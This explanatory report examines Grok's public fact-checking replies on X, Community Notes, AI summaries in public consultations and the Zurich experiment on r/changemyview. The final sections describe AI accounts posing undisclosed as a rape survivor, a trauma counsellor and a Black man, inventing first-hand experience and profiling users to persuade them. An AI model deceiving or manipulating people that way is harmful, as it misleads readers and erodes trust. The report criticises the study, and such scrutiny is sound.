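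Grok may have contributed to the decline in Community Notes activity on X. In a working paper reported on by Indicator, Zhou and Hou projected the trend from the three months before X introduced Grok into threads and compared it with activity in the next three months. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. This comparison can't separate Grok's effect from the effects of other changes on X during those months.

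Relying on one family of models can also produce correlated errors. A Grok model writes most of what the Community Writer submits, Li and Bakker's writer used Grok for its research, and 2.6% of the human notes in their sample cited Grok. Someone who asks Grok about a post and then sees a note with the same claim may not have two independent confirmations. Human raters are the main safeguard, if they check the sources and don't just ask Grok.

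### Grok in the threads

Anyone on X can reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly under its own name. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) collected English-language fact-check requests sent to Grok and to Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that the study's updated count is 1,555,275 requests.

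People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both groups asked more often about posts by Republicans. The choice of bot matters because the two gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both assessed, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Grok's public replies matched the professionals' ratings 54.5% of the time on 100 posts, while the professionals matched one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version, which used 188 posts and three fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

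In the later figures, Grok agreed with the professionals nearly as often as they agreed with one another. But the professionals disagreed on four posts out of ten, so their verdicts are not a firm standard for judging Grok's accuracy. Their disagreement also suggests that people ask about posts that are hard to judge. Agreement would presumably be higher for a claim like the one about injuries in the town, which a single document settles.

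Grok has also failed when reliable information was scarce. During the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew over 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) uses the video as an example of Grok giving users inaccurate and conflicting answers.

### Who sees the answers

Most of Grok's replies on X reach few people, although a public reply could inform everyone who reads the thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X put Grok into threads. The median reply received 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers. About 77% of users asked Grok something only once, although many may have been trying out a new feature.

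Grok's advantage is speed. Half of the requests to verify a post came within six hours of the post, and Grok usually replied to requests of any kind in under three minutes. Among posts that eventually got a displayed note, the median wait was 21 hours. A forum could combine speed with member ratings by letting an AI answer at once and later replacing its answer with one that members have rated, but it would need to make sure the early readers saw the replacement.

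Wack and Warren narrowed a later sample of 47,899 requests, from January and February 2026, to 29,294 posts that were still online and had started a thread. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. In a sample that Wack and Warren checked, Perplexity's model gave the same verdict as Grok on about four-fifths of the posts in each group. So the posts people doubt are often accurate, and doubting them makes people's beliefs less accurate, just as believing a falsehood does.

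Community Notes can't help people who doubt an accurate post, because X never displays notes that confirm a post. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample. If someone on X posted the correct injury figures and half the town doubted them, the doubters could get confirmation from Grok but not from a displayed note.

Grok and the notes sometimes contradict each other. Judging from Wack and Warren's percentages, about a fifth of the displayed notes on these posts flagged something that Grok had judged true. In over a third of those cases, the note disputed the framing or a detail, not the main claim. In the rest, either Grok or the note was wrong about the main claim, and readers would struggle to tell which. Only 30% of Grok's answers linked to or named a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

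### Whether the answers improve beliefs

Records from X can't show whether asking Grok makes people better informed, because users choose when to ask. Someone who tags Grok may already suspect that a post is false, or may want support in an argument. By an automated count, about a quarter of the requests in Wack and Warren's sample were rhetorical or contained no question. If people who asked Grok were better informed than people who didn't, that could be because careful people ask more questions.

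Renault and colleagues therefore ran a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, some of whom saw fact-checks by the bots. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when the researchers revealed that it came from Grok, but not when they revealed that it came from Perplexity.

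This experiment is some of the best evidence that a labelled AI participant of a kind already in use can make people more accurate. It also shows that a model's name can carry a partisan reputation. However, the experiment put the answers in front of people, while a typical answer on X reaches a few dozen, and the total benefit depends on how many people see an answer as well as how much it helps each of them.

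### AI in public consultations

Public bodies also use AI in consultations, and the OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung have reviewed 50 cases. Case reviews can show what AI does in practice, but not whether participants end up better informed than they would have been without it. AI summaries should be tested separately. If the town council received 2,000 comments about the speed limit and had an AI sort them into themes, the one comment quoting the police figures could be lost under a theme called "road safety concerns". The council could pick several checkable facts from the comments before the AI summarises them, then see whether the summary includes those facts.

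### The unlabelled bots on r/changemyview

The best-known field experiment with AI in a discussion forum did not label the AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people to post AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a section of Reddit with almost four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta".

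The summary *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used a model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 contributions. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, an AI judge picked the most promising, and a researcher checked that it wasn't harmful.

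| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Generic AI reply | 17% |
| Personalised AI reply | 18% |
| AI reply in the community's style | 9% |
| Human replies to posts | 3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They assigned posts at random to the three kinds of AI reply, but took the human figure from direct replies on the forum generally, including hasty ones, so the comparison with people was not randomised. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the posters had deleted the rest. Personalisation made no clear difference, which agrees with the small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials.

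A delta measures persuasion, not accuracy, and many of the forum's topics have no correct answer. Some of the replies also gave readers false evidence. The forum's moderators, in a statement that appears in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), said that AI accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People reasonably give weight to first-hand experience, but the experience in these replies was invented.

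The summary also reports that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the replies, whereas nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's private chats recognised the unlabelled chatbot. But the users' silence is weak evidence that nobody suspected anything. The moderators had to reassure members that a forum rule did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts, which suggests people were wary of accusing accounts of being fake. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts by the time the researchers told the moderators about the study.

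The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI, that nobody had consented and that the AI had profiled people from their posting histories. They also said the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics commission again. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

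The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but the university initially defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

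The researchers said in their defence that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. But in the label experiments, telling people that an argument came from an AI hardly changed its effect, so a labelled version of the study might still have measured persuasion. That version would have needed the forum's permission, which the moderators say they would have refused. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied how persuasive its models were by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything to its members.

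A forum willing to host a labelled experiment could learn more than the Zurich team did. Members would opt in, and the operator would limit the trial to checkable questions and randomly choose which threads received a labelled AI reply. Participants, including those who only read the thread, would give a probability for the answer before and after the discussion. The results would show whether the people who changed their minds moved closer to the truth, which a delta can't show.
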